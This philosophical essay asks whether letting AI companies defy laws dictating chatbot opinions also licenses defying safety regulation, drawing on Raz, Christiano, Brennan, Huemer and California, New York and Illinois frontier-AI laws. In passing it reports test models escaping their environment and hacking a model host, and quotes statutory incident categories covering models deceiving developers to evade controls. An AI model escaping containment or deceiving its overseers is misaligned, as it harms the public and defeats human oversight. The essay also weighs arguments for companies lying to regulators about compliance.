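# Whether a norm allowing AI firms to defy value laws also licenses defying safety regulation

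## The objection and the laws it concerns

AI companies decide much of their systems' moral and political outlook, including what a chatbot tells users about abortion or a war, where it stays neutral and which requests it refuses. A legislature can try to take some of these choices away by passing a value law, which is a legal rule about which moral or political outlook an AI system must express, avoid or act on. On one view, a company may disobey a value law it judges seriously wrong, even if a democratic legislature passed it by the normal procedure.

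Legislatures also pass safety regulation, meaning legal rules intended to prevent or repair harm from AI, including rules on testing, disclosure, incident reporting and liability. Companies often judge those rules wrong too. The symmetry objection is that any principle permitting defiance of value laws equally permits defiance of safety regulation. The three main positions on it are that companies may defy neither kind of law, that they may defy both kinds when a law is bad enough, and that they may defy value laws but not safety regulation. The third position needs an asymmetry, a difference between the two kinds of law that justifies treating them differently.

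### Two invented laws

Suppose an elected legislature passes two laws in the same session, by the same majority and after equal debate. Law A requires every public chatbot to present the legislature's view on a disputed moral question. If the legislature has resolved that assisted dying is always wrong, for example, a chatbot must give that answer to any user who asks. Law B requires every large AI developer to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models, and to report serious incidents to a state office within 72 hours. Both laws are in force and carry fines.

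A company might object to Law A because it would have to press one side of a moral argument on millions of people. It might object to Law B just as sincerely. Its engineers may think that a report written in three days will usually get the cause of an incident wrong, or that a published framework gives attackers a list of the company's defences. The two laws also have the same democratic pedigree, so nobody can excuse defying Law A by claiming that the legislature passed it less democratically.

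### The argument in steps

1. If a company may defy Law A, some principle gives it that permission.
2. The principle rests on the company's own judgment that the law is wrong.
3. A company can judge Law B wrong in the same way.
4. So the principle also permits a company to defy Law B.

The conclusion is conditional. It concerns only what someone commits to by granting the permission for Law A, and leaves open whether anyone may defy Law B. Step 4 follows only if "rests on" in premise 2 means that the company's judgment is enough by itself to create the permission. If the permission also has other conditions, a company could sincerely condemn Law B and still lack permission to defy it.

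| Step | Defy neither | Defy both when bad enough | Value laws are special |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A principle is needed | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2. It rests on the company's judgment | Accepts | Divided | Denies |
| 3. Law B can be judged wrong in the same way | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts that a company can condemn Law B, denies that this is enough |
| 4. The principle covers Law B | Accepts, and so rejects the permission for Law A | Accepts, if Law B is bad enough | Denies |

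People who would permit neither kind of defiance see the argument as a reduction to absurdity. They hold that nobody should permit firms to defy Law A, because the same permission would also let them defy safety regulation, which is unacceptable.

Supporters of the middle position can mean two things by "bad enough", and premise 2 fares differently under each. A belief-based permission holds whenever the company sincerely judges the law gravely wrong, so premise 2 survives with a higher threshold. A fact-based permission holds only if the law really is gravely wrong. Premise 2 is then false as written, because the company can be mistaken about whether it has permission. The argument can still be repaired. The principle covers any gravely wrong law, and a safety law could be gravely wrong, so a company could have permission to defy one. But under the repaired argument, a company that wrongly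 judges Law B to be gravely wrong has no permission to defy it.

Defenders of a special case for value laws argue that Law A has a feature that Law B lacks. One candidate is compelled speech, meaning speech the state forces on someone, which US constitutional law restricts. But Law B also makes a company publish things it would prefer not to.

### Obeying, contesting and defying

One possible reason to obey a law one disagrees with is a content-independent duty, which is a duty to obey a law because of how it was made, regardless of its content. Similarly, someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up because of the promise, even after learning that the friend could manage alone. A company that follows Law B only because it finds the law sensible is not acting on such a duty. The duty need not be absolute, just as a person may break a promise in order to drive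 someone to hospital. But if it exists, it applies equally to Law A and Law B, because the same legislature made both in the same way.

Lawful contest means opposing a law by legal means, such as lobbying, suing, leaving the market or declining a contract (the step at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon). Lobbying alone can change a safety law considerably. California's SB 53, the first of the state laws described below, came out weaker after pressure from the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Companies sometimes lobby for stricter laws too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked in August 2026 for SB 53 to be extended to models still in training. OpenAI had not supported the bill until after the governor signed it.

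A company can also do only what a law requires. OpenAI's request followed an incident in July 2026, when two models under internal test escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident even though California's disclosure rules did not cover it. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it might have deserved blame, but it would not have defied SB 53.

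A company defies a law in force when it knowingly fails to comply, whether openly or in secret. The most respectable form of defiance is civil disobedience, which the standard account defines as public, nonviolent and conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law, with the penalty accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007) traces this account to the philosopher John Rawls. A company would fit the definition if it announced that its chatbot would go on giving both sides of the assisted dying debate, notified the state attorney general and paid the fine. It is less respectable for a company to refuse openly but fight the penalty. The least respectable form is deception, where a company tells the regulator that it complies while its model does something else, or leaves an incident out of its reports.

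Ordinary offences are usually secret, because most offenders want the benefit of the breach without the consequences. The encyclopedia also records broader accounts on which civil disobedience may be covert at first, provided that the people responsible own up soon afterwards. Of the two invented laws, Law A is one whose breach any user can discover by asking the chatbot a question, while a breach of Law B's reporting duty tends to be secret, since announcing a refusal to report a serious incident would reveal that one had occurred.

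The symmetry objection applies in full only to defiance. The same argument about lawsuits would conclude that a company which may sue over Law A may also sue over Law B, which is true and bothers nobody because a court makes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that if breaking the law is morally wrong, civil disobedience needs a special justification that legal protest does not. Looking for that justification introduces a principle, which raises the worry about what other laws the principle would permit companies to defy.

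Lawful opposition to a safety bill can still do damage, because lobbyists can strip the bill of provisions that an openly defiant company would merely have ignored. But legislators vote on the weaker bill and answer to voters for it, whereas a defiant company substitutes its own decision for theirs.

The argument also assumes a reasonably just democracy. David Lyons, whom the encyclopedia cites, argues that the segregation laws of the American South had no moral claim to obedience, so breaking them needed no justification. Under a regime like that, neither Law A nor Law B would have any presumption in its favour.

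### The safety laws of three states

Law B is close to real legislation. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, which all three define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

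*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), the first of these laws, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Defying this duty would be a little odd, because the company would be disobeying much that it wrote itself.

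The reporting duty leaves a company less freedom. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with, theft of or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

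The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the closest real match to Law B. Its 72-hour period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a developer cannot delay it by declining to reach a conclusion. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that includes their major owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the developer. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, neither of the other two states has a comparable requirement.

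| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | March 2026 (final version) | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | In force since January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline when life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
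| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Accepting these penalties may be a weak sign of sincerity. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so a company could pay it publicly without giving up much.

All three laws leave some room for a company's own judgment. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe the reason for the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The engineers who feared giving attackers a list of defences can therefore lawfully redact it. A developer also avoids the penalty for a false statement about risk if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Self-certification would let a company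 decide, with no outside check, that its case falls under an exception to the law. That is a much larger allowance than either of these, and it would work against the purpose of the laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

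The three states' laws mostly require companies to disclose information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Moses (2026) is less satisfied, noting in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California sets no substantive standard a model must meet before release. A company that defied safety regulation in these states would thus mainly be withholding documents and reports, which regulators need to judge whether its objections were sound.

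The laws are still unsettled. OpenAI requested a tougher SB 53 in the last days of California's legislative session, and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In mid-November, Moses still summarised SB 53 by its original duties. New York has opened registration, and its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. But a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, Moses reports, and a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Congress passed such a bill, companies could disregard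 the overridden state rules without defying the law.

### The search for a real Law A

Law A has no equally good match. The three states' framework, reporting and audit duties do not specify what a developer's model must say about a moral or political question. The best-known rules that do something like this come from executive bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023 that require services to uphold "core socialist values". President Trump's executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. Because the order operates through purchasing, a company that objects can decline to sell.

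No statute passed by an elected legislature stands out as a clear case of a value law in the sense of Law A. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination is a possible candidate, but it deals more with unequal treatment in decisions such as hiring and lending than with the opinions a chatbot expresses. State legislatures pass AI bills quickly, so a closer match may already exist or may soon. For now, a company that claimed a general permission to defy laws it judged wrong would find more safety rules than value laws to apply it to.

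## The case that companies may defy neither kind of law

A company that refuses to follow Law A can defend itself by arguing that refusing is right because the law is gravely wrong, or by claiming a right to disobey any law it conscientiously rejects, even if it has misjudged this one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished these defences in *The Authority of Law* (1979), in a chapter reprinted in Bedau's anthology *Civil Disobedience in Focus*. His objection to the second defence is a general form of the symmetry objection.

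Raz argues that people need rights only to do things they should not do, because a right action is already justified. His example is the Soviet Union, where anyone could voice the Communist Party's opinions. Even a party member who thought those opinions true would have to admit that the country had no freedom of expression, because people could not express opinions he thought false. A right to civil disobedience would likewise protect people acting for wrong causes as well as right ones, so anyone who claimed it would have to grant it to political opponents.

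A company that claimed this right against Law A would therefore have to grant it to a company that sincerely rejects Law B's reporting duty. Restricting how companies may disobey would not separate the two cases, because a company can defy either law openly and pay the fine. Raz suspects that writers require disobedience to be open, nonviolent and a last resort partly because they tacitly treat it as a right. If the merits of the cause don't count, only the manner of disobedience can be regulated.

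### Taking part in politics instead

Raz assumes that everyone has a right to political participation, which is a right to try to get society to adopt the aims they support, whatever those aims are. Since the right cannot depend on the aims, its limits have to fall mainly on the means of pursuing them. Raz calls a state liberal if its law adequately protects this right.

A liberal state adequately protects its citizens' right to participate, so that right cannot entitle a citizen to hold an illegal protest. If it did, the law should have allowed the protest, and the state would not be protecting participation adequately. In an illiberal state, people normally do have a right to civil disobedience, which covers roughly the part of their right to participate that the law fails to recognise.

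AI companies would struggle to show that the law shuts them out of politics. Pressure from the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it passed, and a company can sue over a law afterwards. Also, Raz's right belongs to persons. A company's owners and staff can already exercise it themselves, and it is unclear why the company should have a separate one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Raz. David Lefkowitz points out that even a fair democracy must eventually stop debating and decide, so a view may lose only because its supporters lacked time or resources. He concludes that the right to participate should include a right to keep contesting the result through suitably constrained disobedience. This is a good argument for a small group that never got a proper hearing, but a much weaker one for a company that could afford to lobby throughout the session.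 Another reply is that real states vary in how liberal they are, and are more liberal in some areas than in others, so Raz's conclusion is a matter of degree. But this gives no reason to treat Law A and Law B differently unless companies had less chance to oppose one of them.

Raz accepts that a state that is liberal in his narrow sense can have any number of grossly unjust laws, and that it will sometimes be right to break one. But the lawbreaker has no claim to be tolerated by people who disagree. If a company defies Law A and Law A really is terrible, people who recognize this should approve. An attorney general who thinks the law is sound, however, has no duty to hold back and may seek a proportionate penalty.

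This leaves the first defence, which Raz protects from the symmetry objection that it is unfair to deny others what one allows oneself. He replies that this objection applies only to people who claim a right to disobey. Someone who relies on the justice of her cause allows everyone, herself included, to disobey for similarly just aims but not for bad ones. A company could therefore defy Law A because that law is gravely wrong and still condemn a rival for defying Law B, provided Law B is decent.

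He also cautions that a company may be less certain than it should be before disobeying, and that disobedience is divisive, especially where nobody has a right to it. These cautions make defiance harder to justify but don't rule it out. To rule it out, the position needs a reason why a company should obey even when it has judged the law correctly.

### Overruling other people's votes

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano offers such a reason. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) summarises his theory. People who live under common laws disagree about what justice requires, and each has a fundamental interest in having their judgment respected. Society should therefore treat them as equals in a way they can all see, a principle he calls public equality. Giving each person an equal say in making the law achieves this. In his theory, that equal say gives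 the law authority, which creates a content-independent duty to obey it, of the kind described earlier.

On this account, being right about a law does not excuse a company for defying it. Suppose the legislature is mistaken about assisted dying and the company knows it. The company's executives have already had their votes, like everyone else. If they now instruct the chatbot to ignore Law A, they take a further and much larger say over a question on which their fellow citizens had one vote each. In his book, Christiano compares this to "treating myself like a god or the others like children". The philosopher Jason Brennan quotes the line in *Judgments of Superiority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), where he attacks the argument.

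Brennan thinks it isn't insulting to have better judgment than other people on some topic. He believes his plumber knows more about plumbing than he does, but that this doesn't make the plumber a better person. Telling people you know better can be rude, but not when something important is at stake. If a shopper is choking, a surgeon should say he is a doctor and take charge, and it would be wrong for a bystander to propose, in the name of equality, a coin toss to decide who helps.

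Brennan's examples suit Law B better than Law A. An AI company's engineers may well know more than legislators about how long it takes to find the cause of an incident, but they have no comparable expertise on assisted dying. If superior knowledge justified defiance, it would excuse companies from safety regulation more readily than from value laws. Most defenders of a special case for value laws want the opposite. He also believes that some people have better moral and political judgment, but people agree much less about who they are than about who is a surgeon.

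Brennan also answers Christiano's worry that people who put their own judgment first will favour their own interests. He says voters mostly vote for what they take to be the national interest. That evidence is about large electorates and does not carry over to a company deciding whether to obey a rule that costs it money.

The more basic reply to Brennan is that believing one knows better is different from acting as if that belief settled the matter for everyone. Christiano can accept the engineers saying publicly that the 72-hour deadline is foolish and proving it to a committee, but he objects when they stop filing reports. The surgeon in the shop differs from the engineers because he is not overruling a vote, and the choking customer would presumably want his help.

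Christiano sets narrow limits on democratic authority. He argues that democratic decisions have authority because they publicly treat people as equals. A law that clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights publicly treats people as unequal, so it has no authority. The liberal rights he means are privacy and freedom of conscience, association and expression, and he adds a minimum of economic resources. Ordinary injustice does not remove a law's authority, because most legislation rests on controversial views about justice, and the purpose of democracy is to let people act on those views by voting.

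For Christiano, such a violation cancels the duty to obey rather than merely outweighing it. His critic Corey Brettschneider thinks a democratic decision always keeps some weight. Christiano answers with the example of a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If the majority's decision had weight of its own, it should easily outweigh so small a loss, yet a court would be right to strike the law down. He also denies that accepting punishment shows that the lawbreaker had some duty to obey the unjust law. It may only show good faith or respect for the legal system in general.

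### "A law unto himself"

American judges reached a similar view from a different starting point. In 1879 the Supreme Court decided the appeal of Reynolds, a Mormon whom a Utah court had convicted of bigamy. At trial he proved that his church taught polygamy as a duty, and that men who refused it when circumstances allowed faced damnation. The trial judge refused his request to tell the jury to acquit him if he had married out of religious duty. In *Reynolds v. United States*, Chief Justice Waite described the issue as whether a person who knowingly breaks a properly enacted law is guilty if he has a religious belief that the law is wrong. A company that defies Law A is in nearly the same position, except that its belief is not religious.

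In a passage that the National Constitution Center excerpts, Waite upheld the conviction by arguing that if belief excused polygamy, it would also excuse human sacrifice. Accepting the excuse, he wrote, would allow every citizen "to become a law unto himself". This is the symmetry objection, with polygamy in place of Law A and human sacrifice in place of Law B. It has the same weakness, because it assumes that belief alone would be the excuse. A principle that also considered harm to others could excuse polygamy and still forbid human sacrifice.

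The Court returned to the point in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), which appears in the Boisi Center's *Religious Toleration in America*. A drug rehabilitation organisation had fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogen, at a Native American Church ceremony. Oregon then refused them unemployment benefits. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that religious belief does not excuse anyone from a valid law that applies to everybody and does not single out religion.

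He also cited a more practical precedent than Waite's, in which an Amish employer had refused to pay Social Security taxes on religious grounds. The Court replied that it could not distinguish his objection from any other religious objection to taxes. If it excused him, pacifists could withhold the share of income tax that pays for the military, and the tax system would stop working. Exemptions would weaken incident reporting too. A state office that heard only from developers who approved of reporting would learn little about the rest, which may be the ones it most needs to hear from.

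Scalia accepted that his rule would sometimes be hard on small religions. According to the Pew Research Center, he preferred this to a system in which "each conscience is a law unto itself", while Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued against the main point of his opinion. Congress also disagreed with him, and its Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 lets the government burden someone's religious practice only if the burden serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, according to Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith*. Several conservative justices have since suggested that the Court decided *Smith* wrongly, according to the National Constitution Center.

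Someone who believes companies may defy neither kind of law could still support a conscience clause in Law A, or a longer deadline in Law B for incidents that take time to diagnose. When Congress writes an exemption into the law and a judge decides who qualifies, no company is deciding for itself whether to obey.

Another part of *Smith* helps the position less. Scalia also wrote that the government may not compel anyone to affirm a religious belief, and he cited two earlier decisions that struck down compelled expression on free speech grounds, one about a compulsory flag salute and the other about a slogan on car number plates. Law A, which puts the legislature's opinion into a chatbot's answers, looks more like the flag salute than like a ban on peyote. Even a judge who firmly rejects exemptions that people grant themselves may therefore treat the two hypothetical laws differently.

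But a judge who does so is deciding a case, and the company that brought it has challenged the law by lawful means. The line between lawful challenge and defiance is less clear when the only way to get a ruling is to break the law first. Kent Greenawalt, a legal scholar whose chapter follows Raz's in Bedau, thinks that a person who is reasonably sure a law is unconstitutional may disobey it to test it, as long as he will accept the court's decision. The same holds if he has a serious argument that will probably lose, though perhaps only for as many cases as it takes to raise the issue. If he knows that every court will reject his reading, putting his moral objection in constitutional language adds almost nothing to his justification for disobeying. Greenawalt notes that courts can sometimes rule on a law before anyone has broken it. When they will, a company doesn't need to break the law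 to test it.

### Companies as private governments

Raz and Christiano had mainly individual citizens in mind. Scheuerman (2025) argues in *Corporate civil disobedience* that large companies have a weaker case for breaking the law than citizens do. He is responding to Susanna Kim Ripken, a business law professor who thinks that corporate lawbreaking can serve the same values as lawbreaking by citizens.

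Scheuerman's central claim is that most large for-profit companies are private governments. Managers give employees orders backed by penalties, and employees have no vote. They can leave, but usually only for another company run in much the same way. Most shareholders are now institutions, such as pension funds, that hold a given share briefly and have little say in what managers do. When a company announces that its conscience forbids it to obey a law, it is expressing the conscience of a few executives or owners.

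He then compares such companies with the standard account of civil disobedience:

- Civil disobedience is conscientious. A company's moral deliberation can leave out most of the people whom the decision affects.
- It aims at the public good. Executives have to put shareholders first, and corporate lawbreaking has mostly served private interests.
- The lawbreaker accepts the penalty. Nobody can imprison a company, and a fine may fall on staff and investors who had no part in the decision.
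- It is usually a tool of the weak. Large companies already have more political influence than almost any citizen.

The last of these supports his conclusion about political equality. If large companies may also break laws on principle, people who already have more than an equal say gain another way to prevail after they have lost. Scheuerman argues that corporate principles are unreliable, citing American business leaders who spoke out against some of President Trump's policies in his first term but sought his favour or kept quiet in the second. This is weak evidence that they were insincere, since fear can also silence sincere people, but it is better evidence that companies can't be counted on to resist when doing so could harm them.

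A critic could use the idea of private government to defend Law A. An AI company that decides what its chatbot says about abortion already exercises power over people who did not elect it, and Law A at least gives that decision to a legislature. But a user who dislikes one company's chatbot can try another, while Law A imposes the same answer on every chatbot. Scheuerman's argument gives a reason to prefer that the legislature decide rather than the company, though it does not show that either should choose one moral answer for everybody.

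He makes a partial exception for small businesses. During the civil rights movement, two hotels in Atlanta and a restaurant called the Green Frog refused to follow segregation laws and faced pickets, boycotts and heavy losses. These were fairly small family businesses whose owners made the decision themselves and bore much of the losses, so their disobedience looked more like a citizen's.

In the invented example, this exception might give a small firm some case for defying Law A, which covers every public chatbot, even one run by two people. It doesn't apply to Law B, because Law B and the heaviest duties in the three real state laws cover only large developers. The difference comes from the size of the firms each law covers, and would disappear if the legislature extended Law B to small developers or exempted them from Law A.

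Scheuerman's larger exception is for democracies under authoritarian attack. Rawls designed his account of civil disobedience for nearly just societies, and accepted more militant resistance elsewhere. Scheuerman applies this to countries that are becoming less democratic. He considers Hungary and India partway through that change, and thinks the United States will probably join them if Trump and his allies succeed in destroying its democratic norms and institutions. As a country becomes less democratic, corporate lawbreaking does less damage to political equality, because less of that equality remains. Companies may then break the law in a good-faith effort to resist authoritarianism. He does not expect much resistance from them, since large companies often do well under right-wing dictatorships.

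This exception covers both kinds of law in principle, but it would probably justify defying value laws more often, since a government that wants to control opinion has an obvious reason to regulate what chatbots say. Such a government could also abuse safety regulation, for example by demanding incident reports to harass a developer that had criticised it. The exception is hard to apply because somebody has to decide when a democracy has declined far enough, and a company that dislikes a law has an incentive to conclude that the country which passed it is no longer a proper democracy.

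### How bad the law can be

An absolute duty to obey the law would have consequences that few people who find the symmetry objection convincing would accept. If a legislature with good democratic credentials ordered every public chatbot to tell users that members of a small religious minority are dangerous, companies would have to broadcast this to millions of people.

A defender of the strict rule can answer that the company could switch the chatbot off. Unlike a conscript who objects to a war, who often has no lawful way out, a company can usually withdraw its product. The rule then requires companies to comply or leave, so no company has to repeat the slander. But leaving doesn't help the minority, because users will move to chatbots that comply and hear the slander there. The answer also fails if a government forbids withdrawal, as it might if it regarded chatbots as essential infrastructure.

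None of the three philosophers would defend the strict rule without exceptions. Raz would ask whether disobeying this law is right, and it might well be. Scheuerman objects to companies breaking the law in ordinary democratic conditions. Christiano's answer is harder to work out. The law takes away nobody's vote or freedom of speech, but it is hard to imagine a more public way of treating people as inferiors. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff calls laws that do not morally bind the people they address "authority gaps". He suggests that democratic states may have fewer of these gaps, not that they have none.

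A defender therefore has to choose between a strict comply-or-leave rule, which keeps the position distinct but abandons the minority in cases like this one, and a rule with exceptions. Exceptions would avoid abandoning the minority but bring the position close to the view that companies may defy both kinds of law when a law is bad enough. The two positions would then differ only in the size of the exceptions and in Scheuerman's particular distrust of large companies.

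### Whether the limits bring an asymmetry back

Christiano's limits create a further problem for anyone who relies on him to oppose defiance of both kinds of law. Freedom of expression is among his core rights, and Law A is about expression. If Law A clearly violates the core of that right, it has no authority and the company has no duty to obey it on democratic grounds, but Law B keeps its authority. The opponent of defiance would then have to concede that value laws are a special case.

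The concession is smaller than it looks, partly because it is unclear whose freedom Law A violates. Public equality is a relation between people, and Law A leaves everyone at the company free to say what they like about assisted dying in their own names. Users may have a better complaint, since they can no longer get a chatbot's answer that the legislature has not dictated. Christiano also requires the violation to be clear, because everyone must be able to recognise public equality despite their other disagreements. A law that made chatbots hide the opposition's candidates from voters would be a clear violation, but people could reasonably disagree about whether Law A is one.

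Laws of either kind can also fall within or outside these limits. A safety law that required developers to attach users' private political conversations to every incident report would lose its authority because it violated privacy. A value law that merely required chatbots to mention both sides of a disputed question might keep its authority. So Christiano's account does separate laws that companies must obey from laws they need not, but the distinction depends on whether a law violates core rights.

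Christiano would let courts enforce these limits where they reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and leave other laws alone. He is not sure that American courts do. Still, if a law has no authority, a company has no moral duty to obey it, even before a judge rules. But a company that disobeys first and turns out to have read free expression too broadly has overruled its fellow citizens in the way Christiano condemns.

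## The case that companies may defy both kinds when a law is bad enough

The symmetry objection works as a reduction to absurdity only if defying safety regulation is always unacceptable, which supporters of the middle position deny. Suppose the legislature amends Law B so that a developer must publish, within 72 hours, the exact steps someone used to break into a hospital's computers with its model. The company knows that other hospitals have the same flaw and need two weeks to fix it, so publishing on time would help attackers copy the method. The real state laws avoid this problem by allowing redaction, but the invented law does not. Most people would probably want the company to miss the deadline.

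The hard part of this position is deciding how bad a law must be before companies may defy it. Some philosophers who reject a general duty to obey the law set a demanding standard, while several writers on business and regulation use a looser one.

### Treating the state like a private wrongdoer

In *When All Else Fails*, Brennan (2019) defends the moral parity thesis, the view that anyone who may lie to, sabotage or attack a private person in self-defence or defence of others may do the same to a government official under the same conditions. He rejects the special immunity thesis, the view that officials, at least in democracies, have extra protection against such resistance when they act unjustly in their official role.

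Brennan argues from pairs of similar cases. In the first case of one pair, a health guru decides that caffeine is dangerous and imprisons coffee drinkers in his basement. In the second, town leaders ban marijuana despite overwhelming evidence that it is less harmful than alcohol, and the police raid a woman's house. Anyone who thinks a coffee drinker may fight off the guru's followers but the woman may not resist arrest has to explain the difference, and Brennan thinks every such explanation fails.

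One consequence Brennan lists is that corporations may lie about their compliance with "wrongful or punitive regulations". He treats this as defensive action rather than civil disobedience because it only tries to stop a particular injustice, so he sees no need for it to be open or for the person to accept a penalty.

The thesis holds that lying to officials is permissible under the same conditions as lying to anyone else, but it does not specify those conditions. We can apply it to Law A by imagining a rich neighbour in place of the legislature, who threatens to seize the company's money unless its chatbot tells every user that assisted dying is always wrong. The company could refuse, and if it had no better way to protect itself, it could probably pretend to have complied. Under the thesis, it could treat the state the same way.

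The better comparison for Law B is with people who live beside a chemical plant and demand prompt warning of any leak. They have a good claim to that warning because the plant's owners are exposing them to danger, and a manager who lied to them would not be defending anybody from injustice. A state office that collects warnings on the public's behalf has a similar claim, so parity does not permit the company to deceive that office.

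The neighbours' claim does not require a deadline of exactly 72 hours, and a company might think five days would be fairer. Brennan's advice on caution suggests that the company should accept 72 hours. He imagines a car crash in which the other driver really owes him $3,000, but both insurers and an impartial mediator settle in good faith on $2,700. He says he should accept the loss and not hack the driver's bank account for the other $300. People disagree about justice and about the facts, so a law may be good mainly because it is a compromise everyone can live with. He also says people should generally use peaceful means of settling disputes when these are available, so a company that objects to Law A should go to court before it tries deception.

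Sepe, in a review also titled *When All Else Fails*, argues that Brennan neglects what happens when everyone knows that such resistance is acceptable. People with selfish motives can imitate people with just ones. And if voters knew that politicians could justifiably lie to them, they would stop believing anything politicians said. This second argument applies even more strongly to incident reports, which are useless unless the state office can believe them. If developers felt entitled to lie when they considered a rule wrongful, the office would have to doubt honest reports as well.

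Brennan could reply that he permits lying only about regulations that really are wrongful, so a company that lies about Law B acts wrongly on his view too. That is a fair answer to the charge that his principle excuses too much. But the state office still cannot tell from a report whether the company that wrote it felt entitled to lie.

### Laws without authority

In *The Problem of Political Authority*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2013) argues that no state has authority, by which he means both a special right to rule and the power to create duties to obey its laws whatever those laws say. In one of his examples, colleagues drinking in a bar vote that one of them must pay for everybody (University of Colorado Boulder, 2011). He finds it unclear why a democratic state is any different. One possible difference is that drinkers can pay separately, while people who share a country need some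 common rules.

In his book, Huemer also answers Christiano directly. He argues that nobody has to respect other people's judgment when they know it to be defective, and that obeying the law does not meaningfully support democracy. In his view, Christiano's duty to uphold equality either makes absurd demands on people or is too weak to require obedience. He adds that the state treats citizens as inferiors when it forces them to obey. Brennan takes a similar view of authority. In a post for Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), he wrote that most political philosophers now seemed to think that some governments may rule legitimately but that none has general authority over its citizens.

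People would still have reasons to comply with many laws. Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013) illustrates Huemer's view with an order not to slap strangers' crying children on an aeroplane. Passengers should comply, but only because they would have good reasons not to slap the children even without the order.

Huemer therefore judges laws by their content. He considers them justified when they protect individual rights, and unjustified when they enforce morality for its own sake, protect adults from themselves or enrich a favoured group. Law A is close to a law that enforces morality, although it dictates an opinion instead of banning an act. Law B would be justified if it protects people from injury, but a safety law that established companies designed to keep out small rivals would not be.

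On this view, a company's reason to follow Law B depends on whether reporting prevents harm, which it does only if somebody reads the report and acts on it. If the state office filed every report unread, most of the reason to send one would disappear, whereas a duty to obey the law regardless of its content would remain. A company could therefore defend not reporting by citing an incompetent regulator as well as a badly written law.

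Another of Huemer's arguments applies poorly to AI companies. He says that one individual's obedience makes no difference to whether the state can provide its main benefits. That is plausible for one taxpayer among millions, but Law B covers only the few large developers. If one of them stopped reporting, the state might not learn about a substantial share of serious incidents. By Huemer's reasoning, then, a large developer has more reason to obey Law B than most citizens have to obey most laws.

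He also thinks that people who disobey unjust laws should evade punishment when they can, so he would not require a company that defies Law A to pay the fine. But he denies that people may do whatever they believe is correct. So the permission he defends is fact-based, like Brennan's as reconstructed above.

Even readers who share Huemer's dislike of bad laws worry about how people would use this permission. In Cato Unbound's *Response to Huemer on Authority and Hassoun on Poverty and Redistribution* (2013), Tom Palmer argues that it is better to replace stupid or unjust rules while keeping a general culture of rule-following. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2014), accepts disobedience more readily but wants people to investigate painstakingly whether a law is just before they break it. A large AI company has more money to spend on such an investigation than most people do,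 but it also has more money at stake in the answer.

### Breaking rules because they are pointless

Charles Murray, a social scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, applies civil disobedience to everyday regulation. In *By the People* (2015) he proposes a campaign of systematic disobedience, with private donors paying for the legal defence. According to The Federalist's *What Charles Murray Gets Right About Civil Disobedience* (2015), he wants people to disobey laws that are "pointless, stupid, or tyrannical", especially laws that interfere with earning a living, running a business or using their own property.

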